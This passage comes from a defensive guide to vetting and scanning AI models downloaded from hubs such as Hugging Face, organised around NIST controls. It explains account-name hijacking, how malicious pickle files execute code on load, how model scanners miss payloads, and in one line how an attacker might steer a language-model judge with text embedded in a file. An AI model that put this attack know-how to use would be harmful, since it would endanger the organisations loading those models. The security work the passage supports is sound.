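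Download counts are no harder to fake than stars. In June 2026 the security company Check Point described a campaign that spread cryptocurrency-stealing programs through GitHub and SourceForge, another software-sharing site. Help Net Security's *Cybercriminals abused GitHub, YouTube and VirusTotal to push crypto-stealing malware* (2026) reported that SourceForge recorded more than 44,000 downloads, of which about 37,460 seemed to come from Android devices. The programs ran only on Windows and macOS. Check Point suggested that the attackers may have used a large set of Android devices to inflate the count. A reviewer can look for such mismatches, but most hub users see only the total.

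A repository's history can also mislead. Netskope, another security company, found attackers cloning well-known GitHub repositories for AI tools and either adding malware in an innocent-looking subfolder or changing the links in the installation instructions. The front page still looked authentic and listed the original contributor, according to Help Net Security's *AI developers targeted via trojanized GitHub repositories* (2026). Hugging Face model repositories also use the Git version control system, so a list of respected contributors there deserves similar caution.

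### Renamed and abandoned accounts

A model's name on Hugging Face consists of an account name and a model name, as in `openai/privacy-filter`. Software usually requests a model by this full name. The name can outlast the account, which gives an attacker two opportunities.

If the owner deletes the account, the model disappears, requests for it fail, and the account name becomes available again. An attacker can then register that name, create a model with the old model's name, and wait for software that still requests it.

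If the owner renames the account or transfers the model, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one. Software that uses the old name keeps working, so its users have no reason to update it. But if an attacker registers the old account name and creates a model there with the same name, the redirect stops and the software downloads the attacker's files, with no interruption to alert its users.

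Legit Security's *Tens of Thousands of Developers Were Potentially Impacted* demonstrated the attack on renamed accounts in 2023. The company collected old model names from the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, and checked which ones now redirected elsewhere. It found tens of vulnerable accounts and suspected many more, because the archive was incomplete. It also took over `sberbank-ai`, the former name of the `ai-forever` account, whose models had more than 250,000 downloads in total.

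Hugging Face told the researchers that it already had a mechanism to protect popular names. The Information reported that the company automatically retired the old names of its most popular models after a change. The mechanism had not protected `sberbank-ai`, which Hugging Face blocked by hand after the report.

The problem remained two years later, when Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, searched cloud catalogues for models whose original authors had deleted their Hugging Face accounts. It found several on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, which are platforms for running models. For each platform, the team registered one abandoned account name and uploaded a model with a payload that opened a connection back to the team's servers. The team deployed the models, gained access to the machines that ran them, and then removed the payloads.

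The team also found thousands of open-source projects, some well known, that referred to names an attacker could claim. Kaggle, a data science site owned by Google, also offered vulnerable models. A company could therefore receive a hijacked model from a large cloud provider without visiting Hugging Face, which somewhat weakens the case for relying on a catalogue under SR-5.

Google now scans its catalogue every day for models whose authors have gone and blocks those models from being deployed. Unit 42 said it had discussed the issue with Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face, but that the risk still existed.

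To find names that an attacker could take, a reviewer can request each one exactly as it appears in the organization's code. A "not found" response (404) may mean the author has deleted the account. A redirect (307) to a different account means the model has moved, and the reviewer should then check whether the old account still exists. The test misses names that an attacker has already taken, because those requests succeed normally. In that case, a better warning sign is an account newer than the model it supposedly released.

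A redirect may also follow an ordinary transfer. According to Hugging Face's *Repository Settings*, a person moving a repository between two organizations must have administrator rights in the first and at least write access in the second. A transfer is therefore some evidence that the old owner agreed. Someone with a stolen administrator account could also make the transfer, so the reviewer should look for an announcement from the old owner.

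Pinning the revision protects against both forms of the attack. The attacker's new repository doesn't contain the old revision, so the download fails instead of fetching the wrong files. This only works if the organization recorded the revision while the genuine model was still there.

### Licence, documentation, parent model and verification marks

The licence helps determine whether the organization may use the model, but it is poor evidence of the publisher's identity because anybody can copy a licence file. It can still be a sign of a careless publisher. If a fine-tuned model has a more permissive licence than its parent, the publisher may have granted rights it didn't have.

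Good documentation may have been written by someone other than the repository's publisher, as the privacy-filter case demonstrates. Comparing the text with the original developer's page is therefore more useful than judging its quality. In that case, a reviewer could have made the comparison in a few minutes, and it would have revealed the instruction to run an unfamiliar program.

The parent model is the one a fine-tuner or converter started from. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends documenting the origins of pre-trained components and their dependencies, but a reviewer often has only the uploader's claims about these origins. One of the malicious `anthfu` repositories was named `Qwen3.6-35B-A3B-Claude-4.6-Opus-Reasoning-Distilled-GGUF`, which suggests a Qwen model trained on a Claude model's output and then converted to GGUF. That history would involve at least two companies and one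 or two unknown people, but the name does not prove that any of them took part. A reviewer can check whether the configuration matches the supposed parent's architecture. A mismatch is a good reason to refuse the model, but an attacker who starts from the real parent will pass this check.

Hugging Face also marks some organizations as verified. JFrog's page, for example, has the label "Verified" beside a link to the company's website. The label is useful evidence that an account belongs to the company it names, but it applies to the organization, not to any particular model. Many honest publishers don't have the label, and an attacker who took over a verified account would presumably keep it.

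The reviewer should also find out what a mark means and who put it there. On Vertex AI, a green check mark meant that Google had verified that the model could be deployed, and Unit 42 found it on models whose authors no longer existed. In the November campaign, the attackers' download page displayed a badge claiming that 72 antivirus programs had found nothing, with no scan report to support it. The Hacker News noted that the page also listed a checksum that matched the download, but the match only confirmed that visitors had received the file the attackers intended.

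### Restrictions by origin

Some US rules exclude particular developers regardless of the results of other checks. The defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, directs the Department of Defense to keep AI developed by the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, off the department's systems. Several states, including Texas, New York and Virginia, banned DeepSeek from government devices in early 2025. Other agencies and individual contracts can add their own restrictions. The reviewer should check the rules in force on the day of the decision and record which ones they relied on.

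Where no rule settles the matter, people disagree about whether a model's origin is a good measure of its risk. The main argument for considering origin is that it's difficult to judge a model by inspecting its weights. A government could pressure a developer into training a backdoor into a model, and behavioural tests might miss it. If testing can't rule out a backdoor, it's reasonable to ask who had the opportunity and motive to plant one. NIST's discussion of SR-6 includes foreign ownership, control or influence as part of a supplier review, though only as guidance.

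Much of the concern about DeepSeek involved its app, which sends users' data to servers in China. A downloaded model running on an isolated machine sends nothing to its developer, so a rule written for the app may not address the risk from the weights.

Origin is also hard to define for a model with several authors. If an American company fine-tunes a Qwen model, most of what the weights contain still comes from the Chinese developer, Alibaba. An organization could classify the result as American based on its latest publisher or as Chinese based on its parent model. Classifying by parent would also exclude many models on the hub. Either policy is workable, but the organization has to choose one, and classifying by parent requires reliable information about parent models that it may not have.

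Finally, the named developer may have had nothing to do with the file. `Open-OSS/privacy-filter` imitated an American company's model, so a ban on Chinese developers would not have blocked it. It would have blocked some of the `anthfu` repositories, but only because the attackers happened to choose Chinese models as bait.

A model's origin is enough reason to refuse it when a law or contract requires refusal. Otherwise, origin is better treated as a reason for more testing and tighter isolation, especially where a backdoor could do serious harm. Either way, the identity of whoever uploaded the files still needs to be checked.

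### Making the decision

The table below gives one way to turn the findings into a decision. "Approve" means permission to download the model for scanning and testing, not permission to use it.

| Check | Approve | Approve with conditions | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | The developer's own site links to it | It belongs to a third party that the organization can identify | It imitates a developer that doesn't link to it |
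| Ownership | The owner hasn't changed since release | The model has moved, and the old owner confirms it | The original owner has gone and a stranger holds the name |
| Licence | It permits the planned use | It permits the use within limits that the organization can meet | It forbids the use |
| Documentation | It is complete and agrees with the developer's | It has gaps that testing could fill | It tells users to run an unexplained program |
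| Parent model | There is none, or the organization has approved it | The reviewer can identify it but hasn't assessed it | It is unknown, or the configuration contradicts the claim |
| Origin | No restriction applies | The organization's policy calls for extra tests | A law or contract forbids it |

Suitable conditions include converting the weights in-house, assessing the parent model first, and running the model without network access. Every approval should specify an exact revision. Popularity isn't in the table because it is too easy to fake, and low popularity isn't a good reason to refuse a model from a confirmed developer.

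Suppose that on 7 May 2026 a team at a federal agency had asked to use `Open-OSS/privacy-filter`, then the top trending repository on Hugging Face. A reviewer who trusted the copied model card could have approved the repository based on its parent model and origin, since the card described a genuine model from an American company. Checking the account would have given the reviewer a reason to reject it, because OpenAI had released the model under `openai`. Checking the documentation would have given another, because the instructions included running `start.bat`.

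Either finding is enough to refuse the request. The reviewer has to base the decision on the worst finding, because averaging the results would count the copied material in the attackers' favour. The agency would then report the counterfeit to Hugging Face and OpenAI under SR-11, and the team could submit a new request for `openai/privacy-filter`.

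## Scanning model files for malicious code (SI-3)

Once an organization has approved a publisher, it can download the publisher's model files. SI-3 covers scanning them for malicious code as they arrive. A malicious model can run code as soon as a program loads it, so the organization has to scan the files before loading them for the first time.

### The four clauses

FedRAMP reproduces the text of SI-3 with its blanks unfilled. The right-hand column shows one way to apply each clause to a model download.

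| Clause | What it requires | For a model download |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Tools at system entry and exit points that detect and remove malicious code, using signatures, other methods or both | A scanner that can read model formats, wherever models enter |
| (b) | Automatic updates as new releases appear, within the organization's configuration management rules | Updates for the model scanner as well as the antivirus software |
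| (c)(1) | Periodic scans at a chosen frequency, and real-time scans of outside files as users download, open or execute them | A scan before the first load, and repeat scans of stored models |
| (c)(2) | A chosen response (block, quarantine or another action) and an alert to chosen people | Quarantine, with an alert to somebody who can judge a model file |
| (d) | A way of dealing with false positives and their effect on availability | A procedure for clearing and releasing harmless models |

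In clause (a), a "signature" is a pattern that identifies known malware, not a cryptographic signature that a publisher attaches to a file.

In its discussion of the control, NIST lists firewalls, proxy servers, workstations and notebook computers as entry points. A model can get past several of these without being scanned. Antivirus software on employees' laptops never scans a model that a server downloads directly from the hub, and a network scanner can't read an encrypted download unless the organization decrypts the traffic first. An organization can deal with both problems by sending every download through one machine that scans the files before anyone can use them.

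Clause (c) conflicts with how people usually load models. A single call to the Transformers library can download a model and load it immediately, which leaves no time for a scan. The organization should make the download a separate step and let its systems load only the scanned copy.

Clause (b) is easy to overlook because several model scanners are Python packages, which don't normally update themselves. If a team pins the scanner's version in a build script, the scanner will keep using an old list of dangerous functions while the antivirus software on the same machine updates every day.

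Periodic scans are useful for a similar reason. A stored model doesn't change, but a newer scanner may detect something the old one missed. In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) timed four scanners that read files without running them, and the slowest averaged 5.6 seconds per model. At that speed, rescanning 1,000 stored models would take about an hour and a half, so a weekly scan is practical for most organizations.

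### Why ordinary antivirus software isn't enough

Antivirus software looks largely for patterns from known malware. A malicious pickle file may contain only one harmful instruction, which calls an ordinary Python function with a short line of text, so there is little for a pattern to match. A tool has to read the file as pickle instructions to recognise the danger, and most antivirus software doesn't. Hugging Face runs ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program, on every file, but its *Pickle Scanning* says that ClamAV "doesn't cover pickle exploits".

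*ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) reports results for three malicious models that were already public. ClamAV flagged none of them. VirusTotal, which runs a file through many antivirus engines, flagged one, and only 1 of its 77 engines detected it. One of the two models that VirusTotal missed simply called a system command, and both open-source model scanners in the comparison flagged it.

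Model files may also be too large to scan fully. Antivirus tools commonly limit how large a file they will examine and how much of an archive they will unpack, to avoid slowing the machine down. Weights files often run to several gigabytes, and PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework, normally packs its pickle inside a ZIP archive. Tools built for models have limits too, and Ali and Case capped their own scanner at 5 GB per file and 300 seconds. An administrator should find out a tool's limits and whether it reports skipped files as skipped or as clean.

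An organization could satisfy the wording of SI-3 by selecting only "signature-based" in clause (a) and installing ordinary antivirus software, even if it has no tool that can read pickle files. It is safer to select both "signature-based" and "non-signature-based" and to name the model scanner in the security plan.

### How a pickle file runs code

A pickle file is a sequence of instructions, called opcodes, for a small virtual machine built into Python. Each opcode adds, removes or operates on values that the machine keeps on a stack. Most opcodes only rebuild ordinary data such as numbers and lists. Some can import and call Python functions, a feature designed to let pickle restore complicated objects.

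Hugging Face's documentation gives a harmless example that shows the mechanism:

1. A `GLOBAL` opcode imports `exec`, a built-in function that runs text as Python code, and puts it on the stack.
2. The next opcodes put a piece of text on the stack, in this case a line of Python that prints a message.
3. A `REDUCE` opcode takes the function and the text off the stack and calls the one with the other. The message appears on the screen.
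4. The remaining opcodes rebuild the data that the user wanted, and loading finishes normally.

An attacker would replace the message with something harmful. Ali and Case found a repository from 27 March 2026 that was presented as holding a Qwen2 model. Loading its weights file opened a reverse shell, a connection that gives an attacker a command line on the victim's machine. The repository had 108 downloads in three days, and none of the hub's scanners flagged it. A simpler check of the file's size would have raised suspicion, since the file was 10.2 kB and the model should have needed about 300 MB of weights.

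A scanner can read these instructions without running them, using Python's built-in `pickletools` module to list the opcodes in a file. It notes which functions the file imports and whether it calls them, then compares the function names with its own list. For most model formats, the scanner must first locate the pickle inside an archive or a compressed file.

Pickle is still common enough for this to matter. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created in the year to June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month. It found pickle in 929 of them (9.3%), including repositories from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM.

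Pickle scanning doesn't cover every kind of code in a repository. The fake Privacy Filter, for example, relied on an ordinary Python script, which a pickle scanner wouldn't examine. JFrog (2025) lists other model formats that can carry code, including some TensorFlow and Keras files, and notes that some run that code only when the model makes a prediction. The organization therefore needs to check whether its scanner supports every format it downloads.

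### Forbidden functions and permitted functions

A scanner can compare the imported names with a list of forbidden functions (a denylist) or a list of permitted ones (an allowlist).

ModelScan, an open-source scanner from Protect AI, relies mainly on a denylist. A denylist produces relatively few false alarms, but it can never be complete. Many harmless-looking functions in Python's libraries call a dangerous function internally, and an attacker needs only one that the list omits. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) found 133 functions that an attacker could use in Python's built-in libraries and three common packages. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) argues that a complete denylist would have to cover virtually every Python library, which is impossible in practice.

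The security company Trail of Bits therefore gave its scanner, Fickling, an allowlist, and Fickling now flags any function not on the list. But harmless models also use many library functions. Qin and colleagues found that Fickling flagged 99.5% of the harmless models it managed to scan, so a flag gives a reviewer almost no information.

Hugging Face uses PickleScan, which combines the two lists. If a function is on neither list, the hub displays its name and leaves the user to decide. Liu and colleagues doubt that this works, because many of the dangerous functions have harmless-sounding names and users who repeatedly see warnings about safe models stop reading the warnings.

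Both kinds of list share a weakness because they classify functions by name. For instance, `getattr` fetches a named part of a Python object. YOLO models, a popular family for detecting objects in images, use it to fetch their own processing step, but an attacker could use it to reach a system command. Forbidding `getattr` therefore blocks the YOLO models, while permitting it may let the attacker through.

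Pradhan and colleagues showed that an allowlist is only as reliable as the software installed on the machine, because it lists trusted names and doesn't check that the code behind them is genuine. Their attack requires the victim to install a package that the attacker supplies, so controlling package installation is a good defence.

An allowlist is probably more workable for a single organization than Fickling's figures suggest. A hub has to accept models of every kind, but an agency that uses six approved models can work out which functions those six need, add them to the list once, and investigate anything else.

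### What hubs scan, and what their labels mean

Hugging Face scans every file with ClamAV whenever somebody changes a repository, and runs its own pickle scan on pickle files. It also displays results from outside scanners, including JFrog's, which covers all models on the hub, and Protect AI's Guardian, which checks pickle, Keras and other formats for exploits, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*. Pradhan and colleagues found that two other hubs, ModelScope and GitHub, had no scanners made for models, and that a third, OpenCSG, had one but didn't scan the files the researchers uploaded.

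*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) explains that users see the most severe label that any scanner gave, but it also found harmful test files labelled "Safe" because no scanner on the hub supported their format. "Safe" can therefore mean that several scanners examined the file and found nothing, or that none of them could read it.

A missing label is ambiguous too. Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* says that the scan may be pending, may be under way, or may have failed.

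Qin and colleagues counted the labels on 10,125 files that might have contained pickle:

| Result on Hugging Face | Files | What Qin and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| "Safe" | 5,840 | Not examined individually |
| "Caution" | 2,998 | Not examined individually |
| "Unsafe" | 21 | All 21 were harmless |
| No valid result | 1,266 | 685 used pickle and were harmless, 580 didn't use pickle, and 1 was inaccessible |

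In this sample, the "unsafe" label was wrong every time. The sample contained only popular repositories, where malicious files are presumably rarer than on the rest of the hub. JFrog examined all the models on Hugging Face that pickle scanning had marked unsafe and reported that more than 96% were false alarms. JFrog sells a competing scanner and had a reason to emphasise this, but the independent count also found a high rate of false alarms. JFrog also reported that more than 28,000 models were marked "suspicious", including a legitimate one with 3 million downloads a month.

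There are several reasons why a "safe" label from the hub doesn't satisfy SI-3:

- SI-3 requires protection at the organization's own entry points, while the hub scans its own copy of the file.
- The organization can't set the hub's scan frequency, choose its response or decide who receives the alert, so most of the blanks in the control would have no answer.
- The warning may not reach the person who needs it. Protect AI found that a program could download and load a flagged model without receiving any warning, because the warning appeared only on the web page.
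- Hugging Face tells users that its pickle scan isn't foolproof and that checking a file is their responsibility.

The label is still worth recording as extra evidence. An "unsafe" label is a good reason to hold a file until someone reviews it, even though most such files turn out to be harmless.

### How often scanners miss malicious models

Four research teams tested model scanners in 2025 and 2026, and the detection rates varied widely depending on the test files. The table gives results from two of the studies. ModelAudit, PickleScan, ModelScan and Fickling read files without running them. ModelTracer and ModelShield load the model and monitor what it does.

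| Scanner | Pradhan and colleagues: malicious files detected, of 3,000 | Harmless files flagged, of 3,000 | Ali and Case: malicious files detected, of 84 | Harmless files flagged, of 252 | Ali and Case: detected among 41 malicious models from Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | 0 | 0 | 79 | 16 | 23 |
| ModelScan | 0 | 0 | 75 | 16 | 12 |
| Fickling | 3,000 | 2,834 | 2 | 252 | 33 |
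| ModelAudit | Not tested | Not tested | 82 | 91 | 38 |
| ModelTracer | 2,681 | 0 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| ModelShield | Not tested | Not tested | 47 | 0 | 41 |

PickleScan detected 94% of the malicious files in one test and none in another. The 84 files in the first test, by Ali and Case, came from an existing collection, and many used well-known dangerous functions. For the second, Pradhan and colleagues designed 3,000 files to get past scanners, inserting a few dozen payloads into ordinary models. Their result shows that PickleScan and ModelScan missed three kinds of attack, but it is weak evidence of how the scanners would perform against 3,000 different attackers. When the team uploaded examples to Hugging Face, the hub's pickle scan marked two of the three kinds as suspicious, but none of the hub's scanners flagged the third.

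PickleScan's zero false alarms in the same study should also be interpreted with caution. Pradhan and colleagues chose popular text-generation models and checked that the hub's scanners hadn't flagged them as unsafe, which made false alarms from PickleScan, a related scanner, unlikely. Qin and colleagues used 959 harmless files from a wider range of models, including some that the hub had mislabelled, and PickleScan flagged 28.7% of the files it could scan.

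The 41 models in the last column are closer to what an organization might encounter. Ali and Case ran their own tool, ModelShield, on 145,000 models uploaded to three hubs between 25 March and 5 May 2026. It found all 41 on Hugging Face and none on ModelScope or Kaggle. ModelShield necessarily has a perfect score in that column, because the column contains only models it found. The team also ran the other scanners on a subset of 10,000 models. People confirmed that eight models in this subset were malicious, and ModelShield had caught five of them.

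ModelShield did poorly on the 84 files for a different reason. It raises an alarm only when a model does something harmful during monitoring, and 23 of the 37 files it missed ran without doing anything harmful. Most of these only printed a message, while others needed Windows or a missing software package. The last two causes would matter in practice, since a payload that does nothing on the scanning machine could still work on the user's.

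Fickling's two detections out of 84 are harder to reconcile with the other studies. Ali and Case report that the tool couldn't read PyTorch archives and crashed on some files. Qin and colleagues found that it missed only 1.2% of the malicious files it scanned. Differences in how the teams ran the tool and counted its failures probably explain much of the gap.

Liu and colleagues looked for gaps in the scanners. They identified 22 routes by which five machine-learning frameworks can load a pickle, and put an obviously malicious pickle at the end of each. They tested PickleScan, ModelScan and two services on Hugging Face, one of them from Protect AI. All four missed the payload on 19 of the 22 routes. The team then tested the scanners on the 133 functions from its earlier search. Protect AI's service missed 89% of them, and the others missed nearly all.

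### The cause of the failures, and the fixes

Most of these failures happen because the scanner doesn't correctly predict what the framework will do when it loads the file. The framework may open a kind of package that the scanner doesn't recognise, or the file may call a function whose effect the scanner's rules don't cover. A scanner may also stop with an error on a file that the framework can load. If the organization's software treats the error as a pass, it will accept a malicious file.

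Vendors have fixed some of the gaps. Protect AI upgraded its online scanner after Liu and colleagues reported their findings, and paid them a $6,000 bounty. Keras maintainers changed how version 3.9.0 loads one kind of file. NVIDIA fixed one of two problems in its NeMo toolkit but postponed fixing the other for a year because a fix would have made the application unusable. The team behind TorchServe, a program for running PyTorch models, considered the behaviour intended. Scanners still need to check for risky loading routes because some frameworks plan to keep them.

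Updates seem to help. Ali and Case tested newer scanner versions on some of the earlier attacks, and PickleScan detected 11 of the 15 that depended on the choice of function. But those 15 included some well-known dangerous functions that any scanner should catch. No scanner that only reads files detected more than 5 of the 10 attacks that depended on how the file was packaged.

Researchers have also proposed changes to the method. Pradhan and colleagues patched Fickling to check for tampering with the Python installation, which modestly improved its accuracy. ModelShield attributes each system call to the model that caused it, which resembles the kernel monitoring in SI-3(8). Qin and colleagues' tool, DITTO, uses the real framework to find the pickle, simulates the risky instructions without executing them, and uses a language model to assess whether their use looks legitimate. It detected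 all 92 malicious files in the team's own collection and flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones.

DITTO's results depend heavily on which language model it uses to judge files. With one alternative model it made no mistakes, but with another it missed 24 of the 92 malicious files. An attacker could also try to influence the language model with text in the file, and the paper reports only preliminary tests of this. DITTO is promising as a second check but would be risky as the only one.

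For now, an organization can reduce its exposure by running two scanners that work differently and rejecting any file that either one fails to read. Ali and Case recommend combining tools that read the file with tools that run it. The tools that run it must do so on an isolated machine and make a test prediction as well as load the model, because 19 of their 41 malicious models did nothing harmful until somebody used them.

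### False alarms under SI-3(d)

Malicious models are rare, so even an accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms. Suppose an organization scans 10,000 files, of which 5 are malicious, with a scanner that detects 90% of malicious files and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. On average, the scanner would flag about 100 harmless files and 4 or 5 malicious ones.

- True alerts: 5 × 0.90 = 4.5
- False alerts: 9,995 × 0.01 = about 100
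- Share of alerts that are true: 4.5 ÷ 104.5 = about 4%

A reviewer would go through about 23 alerts for each malicious file, and the scanner would still miss one malicious file in ten. A better detection rate hardly changes this, because perfect detection would add only half an alert. The false alarm rate matters much more:

| Harmless files wrongly flagged | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
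|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4.5 | 10 | 31% |
| 1% | 4.5 | 100 | 4% |
| 5% | 4.5 | 500 | 0.9% |
| 28.7% (PickleScan in Qin and colleagues' test) | 4.5 | 2,869 | 0.2% |

These assumptions are fairly realistic. ModelShield found about 4 malicious models per 10,000 on Hugging Face. Ali and Case ran several scanners on a subset of 10,000 models. Together, the scanners flagged 565 models, of which 8 (1.4%) were malicious. An organization that downloads only from vetted publishers should encounter fewer malicious files, so an even smaller share of its alerts would be true.

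SI-3(d) requires the organization to address these false alarms and their effect on availability. If the organization deleted every flagged file, it would lose many useful models. Most of the 21 harmless files that Hugging Face had labelled unsafe were YOLO models, so an agency that automatically rejected "unsafe" files might be unable to use a standard tool for analysing images. Ignoring the alerts would be worse, but reviewing 100 false ones at half an hour each would take about 50 hours, and a tired reviewer may start approving files without looking at them.

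Quarantine is a sensible default because it keeps the file available for review without letting anybody load it. The reviewer can check which functions the file imports and how it uses them, and run a second scanner of a different kind. If the second scanner had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's, it would reduce the 104 alerts to about four true ones and one false one. In practice the mistakes overlap, and PickleScan, ModelScan and Fickling all flagged the same 21 harmless files. A second check would also wrongly clear some malicious files.

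When the reviewer releases a file, the record should include the file's hash, the scanner's version and the reason for the decision. The exception should apply only to that hash. If the reviewer instead told the scanner to ignore `getattr` everywhere, the scanner would miss the next malicious file that used it. The organization can also avoid many of these alerts by accepting fewer pickle files.

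### Testing the scanner with harmless code under SI-3(6)

SI-3(6) requires an organization to introduce known harmless code into the system at a frequency it chooses, and to verify that the scanner detects the code and that an incident report follows. None of FedRAMP's classes includes this enhancement, so an organization has to add it. The test takes little effort and would reveal several of the problems above, such as a scanner that skips large files or one that sends its alerts to a mailbox nobody reads.

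Antivirus vendors have long agreed to detect the EICAR test file, a short piece of harmless text. Hugging Face's documentation uses a repository called `mcpotato/42-eicar-street` as its example of an infected file. Downloading such a file by the normal route would test the antivirus software at the entry point, but it wouldn't show whether anything reads pickle instructions. A fuller test could use these files:

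| Test file | Expected result | What a failure would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The EICAR file | Quarantine and an alert | The antivirus software isn't examining model downloads |
| A pickle that calls `exec` to print a message | Quarantine and an alert | No tool is reading pickle instructions |
| The same pickle in each format that the organization accepts | Quarantine and an alert for each | The scanner doesn't support one of the formats |
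| The same pickle in a file as large as the biggest approved model | Quarantine and an alert | The scanner skips large files |
| A damaged file that the scanner can't read | Refusal | The system treats a failed scan as a pass |
| An approved harmless model | Release | The scanner is blocking models that the organization needs |

The tester should trace each alert to the incident report, because the enhancement covers reporting as well as detection. The test is worth repeating after every scanner update and whenever the organization starts accepting a new format.

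Scanners that judge behaviour need a different test file. ModelShield doesn't flag a pickle that only prints a message, and most of the 24 malicious files that a language model missed in DITTO's evaluation were obvious demonstrations of this kind. These scanners would fail a test that used such a harmless file, even though not flagging it is correct. Instead, the test file could run on an isolated machine, read a fake password file and send it to a server that the organization controls. This imitates theft closely enough to trigger an alarm without exposing real data.

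## Choosing file formats and limiting what a model can run when it loads

A scanner helps only if it detects a malicious file. An organization relies much less on detection if it loads models in a way that prevents their files from running code. The fake Qwen2 model that no scanner on the hub flagged stored its weights in a pickle file, so software that accepted only safetensors would have refused it.

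*PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared two scanners with two restricted loaders, which let a pickle file use only permitted functions. The tests used 84 malicious models and 252 legitimate ones, apparently the same collection that Ali and Case later used.

| Tool | Type | Malicious models stopped or flagged, of 84 | Legitimate models stopped or flagged, of 252 |
|---|---|---|---|
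| ModelScan | Scanner | 75 | 16 |
| ModelTracer | Scanner | 44 | 0 |
| PyTorch's weights-only loader | Restricted loader | 84 | 95 |
| PickleBall | Restricted loader | 84 | 51 |

The restricted loaders stopped every attack but blocked far more legitimate models than the scanners did. Those errors are easier to tolerate because somebody notices immediately when a model doesn't load. When a scanner misses a malicious model, the payload runs, perhaps without anyone noticing.

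### Controls that support prevention

Under SI-10(5), an organization can list approved file formats, such as safetensors for weights and JSON for configuration. The list should cover every type of file in the repository, because a rule that covers only weights would still allow a Python script.

CM-7, on least functionality, requires an organization to configure its systems to provide only the capabilities it needs, and to prohibit or restrict the functions, ports, software and services it lists. All three baselines include CM-7, so an organization can use it even on low-impact systems to block pickle loading, code from model repositories and unnecessary network connections.

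Two enhancements to CM-7 cover software that the organization doesn't fully trust. CM-7(6), reproduced in *CM-7 Least Functionality*, requires listed user-installed software to run in a confined physical or virtual machine with limited privileges. CM-7(7) applies to binary or machine-executable code that comes with little or no warranty, or without source code. It allows such code to run only in a confined environment and with explicit approval from designated people.

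CM-7(7) seems to fit free models because they rarely have a warranty, but an assessor could question whether a pickle file is machine-executable code, since Python interprets its instructions and the processor doesn't run them directly. CM-7(6) is easier to apply if the organization has already classified pickle files as software. No baseline includes either enhancement.

SC-39 (process isolation), which is in all three baselines, requires a separate execution domain for each running process. Any modern operating system already gives each process its own area of memory, which is usually enough to satisfy the control. This gives limited protection against a malicious pickle, because the pickle runs inside the process that loads it and has all of that process's permissions. If the process can read a cloud password, so can the pickle. The organization has to limit those permissions separately,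 through CM-7(6) or AC-6 (least privilege).

### Four options, from strongest to weakest

| Option | What happens to code in a weights file | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Accept only safetensors | The format has no way to hold code that runs on loading | Some models aren't available |
| Convert other formats on an isolated machine | It may run once, away from real systems | Staff time for every model and revision |
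| Use a restricted loader | The loader refuses functions that aren't on its list | Some legitimate models don't load |
| Load in a sandbox without network access or credentials | It runs, with limited access | Engineering work, and a compromised process for as long as the model is in use |

An organization can combine these options. For example, it could use a restricted loader on the conversion machine, and run safetensors models in a sandbox in case the loading software has a flaw.

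### Accepting only safetensors

Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022 as a safer alternative to pickle. A safetensors file has three parts:

| Part | Size | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Header length | 8 bytes | The size of the header |
| Header | The size given above | JSON text listing each tensor's name, number type, shape and position, plus optional notes |
| Data | The rest of the file | The numbers themselves |

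A tensor is an array of numbers, such as one layer's weights. The header entry for a very small one could look like this:

`"layer.weight": {"dtype": "F16", "shape": [2, 3], "data_offsets": [0, 12]}`

This entry describes two rows of three 16-bit numbers in the first 12 bytes of the data. The loader can check the entry, because 2 × 3 numbers at 2 bytes each take up exactly 12 bytes. It then reads those bytes as numbers. Safetensors has no equivalent of pickle's opcodes for importing and calling functions, so a file can't specify any other operation for the loader to perform.

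The loader also refuses a file whose tensors don't exactly fill the data section, according to *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026). An attacker therefore can't append a program to the end of the file.

An attacker can still hide a program among the weights. The 2021 paper "EvilModel" showed that malware fits into the least significant bits of a model's numbers. Loading such a file wouldn't run the malware, because another program would have to extract and start it.

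The main drawback of this option is losing models that exist only as pickle. Kellas and colleagues studied Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. In March 2025, 44.9% of them contained pickle models and about a fifth had no other format, including 29 of the 100 most downloaded. Qin and colleagues' lower figure of 9.3% covers only newer repositories. The two studies aren't directly comparable, but an organization that uses recent models will probably lose far fewer.

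Many repositories hold the same model in both formats, so the download step should leave out the pickle copy. Kellas and colleagues also found fine-tuned versions of well-known language models with an extra pickle file that records the training settings. A system that only runs the model normally doesn't need that file.

### Converting on an isolated machine

If a model exists only as pickle, the organization can convert the weights itself:

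1. Create a virtual machine for this one conversion, with no network connection and no credentials, and copy the model files into it.
2. Load the weights there, with a restricted loader if it accepts them.
3. Save the tensors as a safetensors file.
4. Copy out that file and nothing else, then destroy the virtual machine.
5. Open the file elsewhere, check the tensor names and shapes against the expected architecture, and test the model.

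Each conversion needs a fresh machine because a malicious model could otherwise tamper with the next conversion. A payload that runs in step 2 could also change the weights before step 3 saves them. The resulting file can't run code, but the model might still behave badly, so conversion doesn't replace testing.

Converting a pickle file takes staff time and has to be repeated for each new revision. The converted file's hash won't match the publisher's, so the organization has to record how the two files are related. Conversion is harder if the pickle contains whole Python objects instead of only tensors, because someone has to rebuild the model's structure with code from a trusted library. For an old or unusual model, that may not be worth the effort.

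### PyTorch's weights-only loader

PyTorch added a restricted loader in version 1.13 and made it the default in version 2.6. The loader allows a small set of PyTorch functions and raises an error if a pickle file references anything else.

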